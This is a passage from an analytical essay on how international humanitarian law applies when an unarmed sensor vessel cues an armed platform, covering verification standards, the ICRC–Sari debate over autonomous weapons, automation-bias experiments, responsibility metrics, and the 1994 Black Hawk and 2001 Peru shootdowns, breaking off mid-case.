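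Reacquisition improves both reliability and individuation. The aircrew can check whether the new contact lies inside the search circle and whether its course fits the cue, and they know which object they are about to attack because they are following it themselves. Their verification still isn't fully independent, because they knew from the cue what to expect.

An aircraft that fires on the cue alone depends much more on custody, the continuous tracking of the target. Sari explains that when forces attack a target soon after finding it, tracking keeps the identification valid until the engagement. A vessel that tracks the submarine continuously can do this for the aircraft. But if the vessel lost contact an hour ago, the submarine may be miles away, and the torpedo will home on whatever suitable sound it finds. The commander may then attack a different submarine from the one correctly characterised.

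### How far an attacker may rely on a cue

The law does not require attackers to see the target themselves. Sari recounts that states at the drafting conference rejected an absolute duty to ensure that a target is military because they thought it unrealistic, and settled on requiring attackers to do what is feasible. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. These considerations include the danger to forces who would have to collect more information, and other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. An aircrew sent to attack a submarine should probably spend ten minutes listening with their own sonar buoys if they can do so safely, but less is feasible if the submarine is about to fire on a troopship.

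A court has to judge the decision on the information available when the commander made it. When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it recorded its understanding that commanders decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them. This standard protects an aircrew who reasonably relied on a cue that later proved false, but gives less protection to a commander who could easily have had better information. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use their available technical means to identify targets. So if a navy strips the confidence score from its cues to save bandwidth, whoever approved that design may be responsible for the failure, even if the aircrew did all they could.

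States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari collects their positions:

- A Red Cross commentary of 1987 requires planners to seek more information even if there is only slight doubt. Many writers reject this as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful.
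- Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial.
- The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and rules out "mere speculation".

The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how these standards could apply to a cue. The vessel sent ten false cues for every true one, so a cue by itself had about a 9 per cent chance of being right. That would fail the Norwegian test, and it is hard to see how it could satisfy any of the others. If the aircraft checked each cue with a sensor that recognised every real submarine and wrongly accepted 5 per cent of everything else, an average of half a false cue would pass for every true one. A confirmed contact would then have a 67 per cent chance of being a submarine. That would be enough for an attack under Norway's standard, but probably not under "reasonable certainty".

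The improvement depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. If half of the false cues come from something that fools both, such as a recording of submarine machinery, about 5.25 of the ten survive the second check. The chance that a confirmed contact is a submarine is then only 16 per cent. Forces can reduce this risk by following the Danish manual's guidance, reported by Sari, that the intelligence should come from several types of source, preferably independent ones. Two cues from the same vessel count as one source. A second sonar is better than none, but a magnetometer that detects the submarine's steel hull is a more independent check.

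Other manuals add tests that a cue could fail. The American manual's list of feasible precautions begins with reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information. France requires target information to be recent and sufficiently accurate, and an expert manual on air and missile warfare tells attackers to allow for enemy disinformation. In Denmark and Norway, a target on an approved list still needs checking. The Norwegian manual requires an attacker who loses sight of a targeted person to identify him again. The same reasoning applies when the vessel loses the sound of a submarine.

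Sari thinks the required level of certainty should not be fixed, but should depend on the military advantage and on what would happen if the attacker were wrong. That seems right for a cueing system. Mistaking a whale for a submarine wastes a torpedo, but mistaking a ferry for one could kill hundreds of people. The same 67 per cent confidence that could be defensible in an empty ocean could therefore be reckless near a ferry route.

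### Whether a machine may make the legal judgement

On the fifth rung, nobody examines the particular target before the weapon fires, and lawyers disagree about whether the law allows this. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), takes the stricter view. It accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but holds that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and cannot delegate this to "machine processes".

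An autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it, so the ICRC treats the attack as starting at activation, though it acknowledges that others date it differently. When activating the weapon, the user must be able to judge that every strike it might make will be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active. No one could do this for a weapon searching a city for a week. The ICRC proposes strict limits on area and duration, and would allow these weapons only where there are no civilians and only against objects that are military by nature. In August 2026 it called the Geneva experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

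The ICRC paper gives a similar example. A weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one meant to attack ordinary trucks that soldiers have borrowed is much more dangerous, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks.

Sari makes three objections to this position, most briefly in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). One is that technical and legal tasks overlap. A machine that compares a sound with a stored profile and requires a certain level of confidence is gathering information and assessing its reliability. Article 57 requires both, so the machine is already carrying out part of the legal duty.

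The best reply is that the ICRC also says humans must judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. A judge can accept a breathalyser reading without repeating the test, as long as she can ask whether the device was working. This largely answers the objection in principle. In practice, the commander needs to know how well the classifier performs in the waters where he is using it, and he will not learn that from a one-line cue.

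Sari's strongest objection is that nobody can complete the duty to verify when an autonomous weapon is activated, because verification concerns a particular object and there is no particular object yet. On this argument, the user can decide that enemy submarines are lawful targets, but only the weapon can determine that the object in front of it is an enemy submarine.

The ICRC could answer that a person can restrict the weapon so tightly that everything it might attack is a lawful target. The CAPTOR mine came close to this, since civilian objects did not travel at the depth where it operated. The answer is much weaker on the surface, where fishing boats and warships share the same water. Even in deep water, such restrictions make a mistake improbable but do not confirm what the weapon has found. But Article 57 requires only what is feasible, so making a mistake very improbable may sometimes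 be enough.

The remaining objection is that the ICRC contradicts itself. According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC's paper also requires attackers to keep gathering and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and it warns that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. If the attack starts at activation, someone or something must keep checking information after that. Sari argues that only the machine can do this in a weapon that selects its own targets.

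A human supervisor with useful data and time to act could do some of this checking, and the ICRC does call for effective supervision and timely intervention. But this doesn't fully defend the position, because if a supervisor must confirm each target, people are aiming the weapon.

Sari concludes that a literal ban on delegating legal determinations would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not claim. He has the better argument on the wording of Article 57, which specifies who bears the duty but does not restrict the tools they use to fulfil it. But he also holds that the law requires people to verify a target themselves where they can feasibly do so more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. In his view, attackers may leave all four tasks to the machine only if it can meet the required level of certainty and the military benefit outweighs the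 likely humanitarian harm.

For a launcher that fires on cues from a distant vessel, the two positions would often lead to similar precautions. Under both, the commander would have to know how the classifier fails before switching the launcher to automatic. They would differ over a busy shipping lane, where the ICRC would rule out automatic attacks because civilians are present. Sari would not rule them out in principle, but he accepts that current machines are widely thought unable to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The launcher might therefore have to hold fire whenever a civilian ship was close, or return the decision to a person with enough data to make it.

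### With a person between the cue and the attack

Much of this disagreement disappears when a person chooses the particular target after receiving the cue. That person then has an object to verify and can judge its legal status, so it no longer matters whether the attack began when somebody switched on a sensor. The ICRC paper excludes decision-support systems, and the ICRC states elsewhere that such a system can supply information to a weapon without making the weapon autonomous, if a human makes the decision. The Geneva text excludes weapons whose specific target a person has determined, for much the same reason.

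Technical tasks are still hard to separate from legal ones. The label "probable submarine" describes a source of sound, but "hostile small boat" also contains a conclusion about whose boat it is, and perhaps about what its crew intends. An officer who accepts the second label without seeing the evidence has let the software do part of the legal characterisation, even though she gives the order to fire.

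Small boats make this worse because most are not military by nature. A fishing boat may become a military objective while enemy forces use it to lay mines, and stop being one when they return it. The software has to infer that use from features such as speed, size and course. Sari describes a similar problem by comparing two Israeli weapons. The Harpy homes in on the emissions of hostile radars, and those emissions are what make the radars targets. A bomb modelled on the SPICE-250 recognises objects by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legally relevant facts. A vessel that labels boats hostile by how they move is more like the bomb. It would be safer for the vessel to report "small boat, no identification signal, approaching at 20 knots" and for a person who can be asked to justify the decision to judge whether the boat is hostile.

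Putting a person between the sensor and the armed forces also does not restore lost custody of the target or settle how much of the duty falls on the vessel's staff. Because of automation bias, that person may not check anything. If the attack hits the wrong object, their duties before the attack will affect their liability, but a breach of Article 57 does not by itself make someone a war criminal.

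### Control before the cue arrives

In practice, no single person does all the verification for an attack. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal researcher, joined military targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, including operators, intelligence officers and legal advisers. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes targeting as a process in which people exercise control throughout, starting long before anyone fires.

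In a NATO operation, the alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets and places limits on the campaign. The joint force commander turns political aims into military tasks. Staff then develop, check and rank individual targets, and others work out which weapons or non-violent measures suit each one. By Ekelhof's rough estimate, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, although armed forces often class their work as support. An unarmed vessel fits into this existing division of labour, in which, on her account, most of the people who shape an attack never handle a weapon.

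People can therefore control a cueing system before it detects anything. They decide where the vessel patrols and what score triggers a cue, and they can require crews to find the contact again before firing on a cue older than a set age. Ekelhof argues that autonomous technology may even increase human control by giving people a better understanding of the situation. She also warns that it could cause an unacceptable loss of control if armed forces neglect how it changes their decision-making.

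Her account is more reassuring for a planned attack on a known headquarters than for an attack on a submarine that a vessel detected twenty minutes ago. Sari explains that for targets that appear suddenly, NATO compresses the same checks into a short sequence, often within a single cell. There may be no intelligence analyst between the vessel and the aircraft, and no time to find one. The threshold and the age limit then have to replace checks that several people would make in a planned operation.

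Even when many people share control, a task may have no one responsible for it. In NATO's planned operations, the commander who approves the target list takes responsibility for the earlier checks, and the crew must still positively identify the target before they attack. A navy could do something similar for its cueing platforms by specifying who performs each of the four tasks and what information that person must have. In the submarine example, the hardest task to assign would be confirming that the submarine below the aircraft is the one the vessel heard.

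## Whether the human check on a cue is a real check

Separating the sensor from the weapon seems safe because people on the armed side check the cue before anyone fires. That check may remove most false cues or hardly any, depending on what those people can see for themselves and what they do when their own judgement conflicts with the machine's label.

### Two officers and the same cues

In this invented example, one contact in 500 is hostile, and the sensor flags 95 per cent of hostile contacts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 50,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the sensor flags 95 of them. It also flags 499 of the 49,900 harmless contacts, so about 16 per cent of its 594 cues are correct. As in the earlier submarine illustration, most cues are false because real targets are rare.

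One officer compares each cue with evidence of her own, such as the picture from her ship's camera. She passes 90 per cent of the true cues and 10 per cent of the false ones. Another officer usually accepts the label, and passes 98 per cent of the true cues and 80 per cent of the false ones.

| Check | Hostile contacts passed | Harmless contacts passed | Share of passed cues that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
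| None | 95 | 499 | 16% |
| Deferential officer | 93 | 399 | 19% |
| Independent officer | 86 | 50 | 63% |

In both cases a person approves every attack. If every approval leads to an attack, the deferential officer's ship attacks about 350 more harmless contacts than the independent officer's. But the independent officer lets about eight more hostile contacts go. Neither officer can do anything about the five hostile contacts the sensor never flagged.

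Before the check, the odds that a cue is correct are 95 to 499. The check multiplies those odds by the rate at which it passes true cues, divided by the rate at which it passes false ones. That ratio is 9 for the independent officer and only about 1.2 for the deferential one, so independence matters much more than the presence of a person. A navy would need eleven deferential officers in a row to match one independent officer, provided their mistakes were unrelated, but officers who all read the same label will tend to make the same mistakes.

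The two officers may be equally skilled. If the independent officer deferred to the sensor in 78 per cent of the cases where she thought a flagged contact was harmless, she would pass 98 per cent of the true cues and 80 per cent of the false ones, the same as her colleague. So it would help to know how often people defer to a cue they think is wrong.

### How often people give way to a machine

Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. Respondents could change their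 answer after seeing it, and did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Few respondents were at the top of that range, as only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

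Switching answers after AI advice can be reasonable, because someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. Those with a perfect practice score switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong.

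In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

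This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference, as the authors acknowledge. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

They also call the cadets better calibrated, partly because cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told that testing was still under way. That is a sensible response to information about reliability, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A navy that exaggerated how well it had tested a sensor would probably get the same response from its crews.

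Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice. Only about half of the advice was correct, so they must have kept their first answer in nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. The figure probably overstates their distrust, because in many of those rounds their first answer was presumably already right.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. They ran simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.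 They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants in the laboratory changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. Online participants changed theirs 67.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's humanlike manner explains little of this effect, because people still changed their identification 65.1 per cent of the time when a machine only displayed its answer in a text box. That is worrying because most cues would also arrive as text.

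Participants had some excuse for giving way to the robot. They were unsure of their own answers, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so they couldn't discover that it was guessing. Igloo White's assessment officers also rarely learned whether a call had been correct. Participants were more reluctant to abandon a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so an officer who thinks a flagged contact is harmless might give way less often than these averages suggest.

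We can use these results to estimate what would happen to the independent officer's check if she gave way as often as the people in the experiments did. The estimates for cadets and civilians assume that their first answers were right as often as in practice (77 per cent of the time for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians).

| Whose behaviour she copies | How often she gives up a judgement of "harmless" | Share of passed cues that are correct |
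|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Never | 63% |
| West Point cadets | About 11% | 47% |
| Comparable civilians | About 35% | 30% |
| Laboratory participants in Holbrook and colleagues | 58% | 23% |
| Online participants in Holbrook and colleagues | 67% | 21% |

Officers who give way only as often as the cadets did will still do a lot of damage. When false cues outnumber true ones by about five to one, most of the cues they give way to will be false.

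### What the experiments cannot show about trained crews

None of these experiments tested a trained crew with a system it had used for months. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. A real crew discusses what it sees, follows rules about when it may fire, and answers to a commander, all of which could reduce deference to the cue. Fatigue, fear, and a long run of correct cues could increase it.

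The experiments also differ from cueing in that participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. A watch officer normally sees the label first, so she may never form a judgement that the label could contradict. In this respect, the experiments may overstate how independent people would be at sea.

The rarity of hostile contacts could have the opposite effect. In the drone simulation, half of the marked images showed enemies, while in the invented example only one contact in 500 is hostile. A crew that chased 594 cues and learned that 499 were false would soon stop trusting the sensor. Deference by the officer is most plausible where crews get little feedback or the sensor is usually right.

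A failed check isn't always the individual's fault. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force's procedures may require its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure may show no automation bias and still approve the wrong target.

Military personnel can also be sceptical of a machine in one role and trusting in another. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, found that participants often doubted a robot's grasp of morality, and none described following it blindly. One participant called the system useful for intelligence but didn't particularly trust its advice. A cue arrives as intelligence, so a crew that would question a machine's moral advice might still accept its classification of the boat as hostile, and that classification can largely settle whether killing is justified.

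### Measuring the human share of the decision

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to quantify how much a person contributes, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of zero, and one that goes either way with equal probability has an entropy of one bit. In general, a choice *X* has entropy H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible option *x*.

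Their measure of human causal responsibility is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*)

*Z* is what the whole system does. The *Y* terms cover what the automation measures (*Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ), how it analyses those measurements (*Y*ₐ) and which action it selects (*Y*ₛ). For a weapon whose software labels a contact and whose operator decides whether to attack, the formula reduces to

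Resp(*Z*) = H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*) = [H(*X*, *Y*) − H(*Y*)] / H(*X*)

where *Y* is the label and *X* is the operator's choice.

Suppose the software labels half of all contacts hostile, so H(*Y*) is one bit. An operator who always follows the label attacks exactly those contacts. Only two combinations of label and choice occur, each half the time, so H(*X*, *Y*) is also one bit, and the score is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. If the operator instead ignores the label and attacks half of all contacts for unrelated reasons, all four combinations are equally likely, H(*X*, *Y*) is two bits, and the score is (2 − 1)/1 = 1.

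An operator can ignore the label and still score less than 1. If she and the software each judge 90 per cent of contacts correctly, using unrelated evidence, they will agree 82 per cent of the time because both are usually right. Her score is then 0.68, although she never looked at the label. The score reflects only the part of her judgement that one could not have predicted from the machine's output.

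Applied to all 50,000 contacts in the invented example, the measure gives these scores:

| How the officer treats cues | Share of passed cues that are correct | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Checks them independently | 63% | 34% |
| Usually defers | 19% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 16% | 23% |
| Passes everything | 16% | 0% |

The independent officer scores only 34 per cent because the sensor alone rules out the 49,406 contacts it never flags. The score reflects this, while the phrase "a human approves every attack" leaves it out. But an officer who tosses a coin scores more than twice as high as one who usually defers, even though the coin-tosser's approvals are slightly less accurate. The score measures an officer's influence, whether or not that influence is useful. An armed force that used it to judge crews would also need to measure how often they were right.

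Douer and Meyer calculate that when the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. They assume that both want the same outcomes, and that the operator is rational and knows how good the automation is. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. They also find that an operator who must approve each attack and one who need only veto it can have the same score. That result doesn't account for time, and for a busy operator the difference may determine whether a missile is launched, as Young's distinction between approval and command by negation showed.

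Their measure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot determine how much one officer contributed to one attack. Estimating it for a real crew requires a long record of labels and choices made under roughly constant conditions. Using surveys instead would be difficult for a navy with only a handful of cueing vessels. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a proof of concept for this kind of evaluation, notes that some organisations have too few people in a given role to survey systematically.

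### Actual influence and felt responsibility

Real people don't use automation as rationally as the model assumes. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model with 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student judged whether rectangles came from a "long" or a "short" group, with help from a classification system. The task was easy for half of the students and hard for the rest. Every student used both a weak system, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 per cent of the time. After each trial, the students learned whether they had been correct. Afterwards they answered questions about their own contribution, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 7.

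| Student's task | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with the hard task used the strong system. Those students should have relied mostly on the system, but they overrated their own ability and intervened far too often. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the system every time.

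The students here trusted a good machine too little, whereas the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation trusted a useless one too much. Feedback may explain part of the difference, since only the students received it. Both groups, though, misjudged how their own ability compared with the machine's. More human influence therefore does not always improve decisions, because an officer who overrules a good sensor on a hunch has a larger share in the decision but makes worse decisions.

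The students' feelings of responsibility broadly followed their actual influence. They felt least responsible when a strong system helped them with a hard task, even though they intervened more than they should have. Their opinion of the system's quality affected this feeling more than their actual contribution did. A navy that persuades its crews that a sensor is excellent may therefore make them feel less responsible for what they attack, however much they contribute.

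Sharing the task could weaken a watch officer's check on a cue. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a study of software for choosing job applicants, describes how people who share a task unconsciously leave responsibility to their partners, including automatic ones. The officer has at least two such partners, the software and the staff who supervise the vessel. But hiring is very different from combat, and an officer who may kill someone has stronger reasons to feel responsible.

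### Making the check more independent

A separate sensor on the armed side is the remedy with the clearest support. Douer and Meyer argue that people contribute significantly only when they add something the automation lacks, such as an independent source of information. In the submarine example, the aircraft's magnetometer could be that source. Using a separate sensor takes time and may expose its crew to danger. At long range it may be impossible, as when a ship fires over the horizon on another platform's track and has no sensor of its own that can observe the target.

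The vessel could send the position at once but hold back the label until the aircrew had recorded what they thought the object was, so that the cue would not shape what they expected to find. They would still know where to search, but would lose some help in recognising the object and perhaps some warning of danger. Withholding the label would therefore suit an unhurried search better than a response to an approaching missile. The experiments suggest that it would help only partly, since participants in all three studies of deference committed to an answer before hearing the machine's, and many still changed it.

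**Sending raw data with the cue** can expose a mistake by the software, but a decoy recording that fools the software may also fool an officer listening through headphones. The raw data must also show the feature needed to check the cue. In the harder rounds of the aircraft test, the researchers sometimes covered one of the three identifying features, so respondents could no longer verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

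**Displaying uncertainty** would help most if the display showed the officer how likely the cue is to be correct. In the invented example, "about one in six cues like this is correct" would be more useful than the classifier's score for how well the sound fits. None of these experiments tested such a display, but they did show that people respond to descriptions of how well an adviser has been tested. Horowitz and Kahn found that this information mattered little to people who distrusted AI in general. The figure would also have to be based on data from the waters where the vessel is working, because a smaller share of the same classifier's cues will be correct where hostile contacts are rarer.

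Improving the sensor is an alternative to making the officer more independent. If it flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless contacts, even the deferential officer's approvals would be correct about 70 per cent of the time, a higher rate than the independent officer achieves with the original sensor. However, a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better sensor may therefore produce fewer false cues but make the officer more likely to approve each one.

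**Time to decide** helps if people can use it to get more information. Participants in the drone simulation had no time limit on their first identification, but they could consult only their memory. In the aircraft survey, people switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

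Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but Holbrook's team did not test them on decisions to kill in their own study. Advice on request is also poorly suited to cueing, because the officer may not know there is anything to ask about until the cue arrives.

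Armed forces may use the time they gain to act faster or to cut staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using the Maven targeting software needed 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. The comparison does not show how many mistakes the larger staff caught.

**Planting false cues in training** would let a navy measure how often its crews pass them, the rate on which the whole example depends. Out of 50 false cues, the independent officer would pass about five and the deferential officer about 40. A navy could see this difference after a single exercise, but real operations would seldom reveal it, because nobody may ever learn what a sunken contact was.

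People defer less to automation whose accuracy varies, which gives some reason to expect that planted false cues would also make crews more alert, though none of these experiments tested that. Crews who expect tricks in an exercise may be more careful there than on an ordinary patrol. If a navy plants too many false cues, crews may start dismissing real ones. Exercises should also include hostile contacts that the sensor fails to report, because a crew that relies on cues may stop searching for itself. The aircraft test could not measure that kind of error.

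Planting false cues during real operations would make the test more realistic but also dangerous, because an aircrew sent to an invented contact might find a real fishing boat there and attack it.

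## Three attacks that went wrong at the hand-off

Experiments can test whether one person defers to a machine, but a real hand-off also involves radios, ranks and standing orders. Investigators have reconstructed three attacks in which one crew observed and another fired: over northern Iraq in 1994, over Peru in 2001, and in Afghanistan in 2010. These cases show how the observing side can have information that would have prevented an attack, yet the attacker never receives it. People did the observing in all three, so the cases are not evidence of how well an autonomous sensor detects or classifies.

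### Northern Iraq, 14 April 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from the north of the country to protect the Kurds. The crew of an AWACS, a large unarmed radar aircraft, directed allied aircraft in this zone from over Turkey. F-15 fighters flew in ahead of the day's other flights to check for hostile aircraft. On 14 April 1994, two F-15 pilots found two helicopters, took them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. They were US Army Black Hawks carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. All 26 people on board died.

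The fighter pilots did not know that Black Hawks were in the area, although the AWACS crew did. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reviewed the Air Force's accident inquiry. Its report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), records that the pilots twice told the AWACS crew they had failed to identify the contacts electronically. Nobody replied that friendly helicopters were there. *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014), a paper by a former F-15 pilot who favours autonomous weapons, notes that the AWACS crew never labelled the contacts friendly or hostile, so the pilots had to decide by eye.

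Each pilot made one pass, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. A Black Hawk with external fuel tanks also looks like a Hind carrying weapons. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters as Hinds. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell him, so the identification depended on the lead pilot's judgment alone.

The Airborne Command Element, which represented the air commander on board the AWACS, had the authority to stop the attack. The pilots were supposed to report any unidentified aircraft to it, but they didn't. The accident inquiry left this out of its report because it had concluded that the command element already knew about the intercept. The report also quoted a commander who said the element had no power over such encounters, although other testimony showed that it did. About a week before the attack, the director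 of operations had reminded fighter pilots to report to the element, after F-15 pilots at first ignored its order to break off an intercept.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, tries to explain the AWACS crew's silence in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it, and the helicopters and fighters used different radio frequencies. Each controller could assume the other was responsible for the helicopters. Snook attributes the wider failure to "practical drift", in which each unit slowly replaces the written procedures with habits that suit its own work, and nobody notices the mismatch until the units have to depend on each other.

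This is a better explanation of how competent people could overlook two helicopters than of the pilots' haste. Officials told GAO that they saw no reason for the urgency and that the F-15 pilots' discipline on missions had been poor at the time.

The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, a member of the AWACS crew, who was acquitted. Another received a reprimand as a formal punishment without trial, nine received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. According to Trsek, the wingman had initially faced 26 counts of negligent homicide, while the lead pilot received immunity in return for testifying. Neither flew for the Air Force for three years. The Air Force began listing Black Hawk flight times, which the pilots had lacked, in the daily orders for all aircraft.

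### Peru, 20 April 2001

In the 1990s the United States helped Peru intercept small planes carrying semi-refined cocaine to Colombia. The Peruvian fighters had no radar and could find a plane only by sight, so they relied on an unarmed Cessna Citation, which the CIA operated with an American crew. A Peruvian officer on board, called the host nation rider, relayed messages to the fighter and to a Peruvian command post at Pucallpa. The Americans reported separately to their own officer at the same post.

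Only Peruvians could order an attack, and only a general or his deputy could authorise deadly force. In 1994, US government lawyers had warned that Americans who helped shoot down civil aircraft risked prosecution. Congress then granted these Americans immunity, provided that Peru had procedures to protect innocent people. The command post first had to look for a flight plan. If it found none, a fighter would try to contact the plane by radio and visual signals, then fire warning shots, and only then shoot at it.

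On 20 April the Citation's radar detected a floatplane belonging to an American missionary association. Kevin Donaldson was flying Jim and Veronica Bowers and their two children home to Iquitos. These times come mainly from the CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:40 | The Citation's radar detects the floatplane near the Brazilian border. |
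| About 10:00 | The command post finds no flight plan. |
| 10:36 | The rider calls the floatplane on three radio frequencies and gets no answer. |
| 10:38 | The fighter pilots read the plane's registration, OB-1408. |
| 10:39 | The rider orders warning shots. Twenty-two seconds later, the fighter asks for permission to shoot the plane down. |
| 10:41 | The general, reached by telephone in Lima, gives permission. |
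| 10:45 | The rider sends the registration to the command post, along with another request to shoot. The command post again approves. Soon afterwards, the fighter fires and misses. |
| 10:46 | The American crew hear Donaldson talking to the Iquitos control tower. |
| 10:48 | The fighter fires again, killing Veronica Bowers and her infant daughter, Charity, and wounding Donaldson. |

#### How the identification failed

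The missing flight plan was weak evidence against the plane. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on a Review of United States Assistance to Peruvian Counter-Drug Air* (2001), Donaldson had filed a plan for the round trip by telephone two days earlier. But he hadn't reported his return take-off, so no plan was active when the command post asked. Officers had to look for one by phoning the airports, where staff often checked a wall board listing flights.

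The U.S. Department of State's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001), which presents a joint inquiry with Peru, says that personnel at an air base in Iquitos wanted to be sure the Citation did not mistake the missionaries' plane, OB-1408, for a suspect. They knew it had spent the night near the border, so they asked the control tower about it at about 10:00. The tower replied that the plane was still at Islandia, where it had stopped on the way out. The base did not report the conversation to the command post.

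The Citation had stayed too far back to read the registration, because its crew feared that a smuggler who saw them would escape into Brazil. Once the fighter's crew had read it, the rider could have looked it up in a list he carried, which named the missionary association as the owner. He told investigators that he did not hear the number until the last moments. Nobody consulted the list in the nearly ten minutes between the first reading of the registration and the fatal shots.

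The attempts to warn Donaldson were also flawed. His radio was set to a different band until he saw the fighter, and Peruvian civil aviation had stopped using one of the rider's three frequencies about four years earlier. The fighter never flew in front of him to signal. According to the joint inquiry, the fighter fired warning shots from behind, which Donaldson did not notice. But the CIA Inspector General found no indication of warning shots, and the American crew neither saw nor heard any.

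The fighter crew also misread Donaldson's flying. They reported that he was slowing down and heading into rain, and people in the operation took this for evasion. He was following the river so that he could land on water if his only engine failed. The fighter could not safely fly below 130 knots and he was flying at about 115, so its pilots had to weave to stay behind him.

#### The observers' doubts

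The American pilot, speaking in English, described a single-engine floatplane. The rider, going by the image on his console, told the command post that the plane had twin engines. Nobody on the Citation corrected him. The American officer at the post had received the right description, but the two sides there never fully compared their reports.

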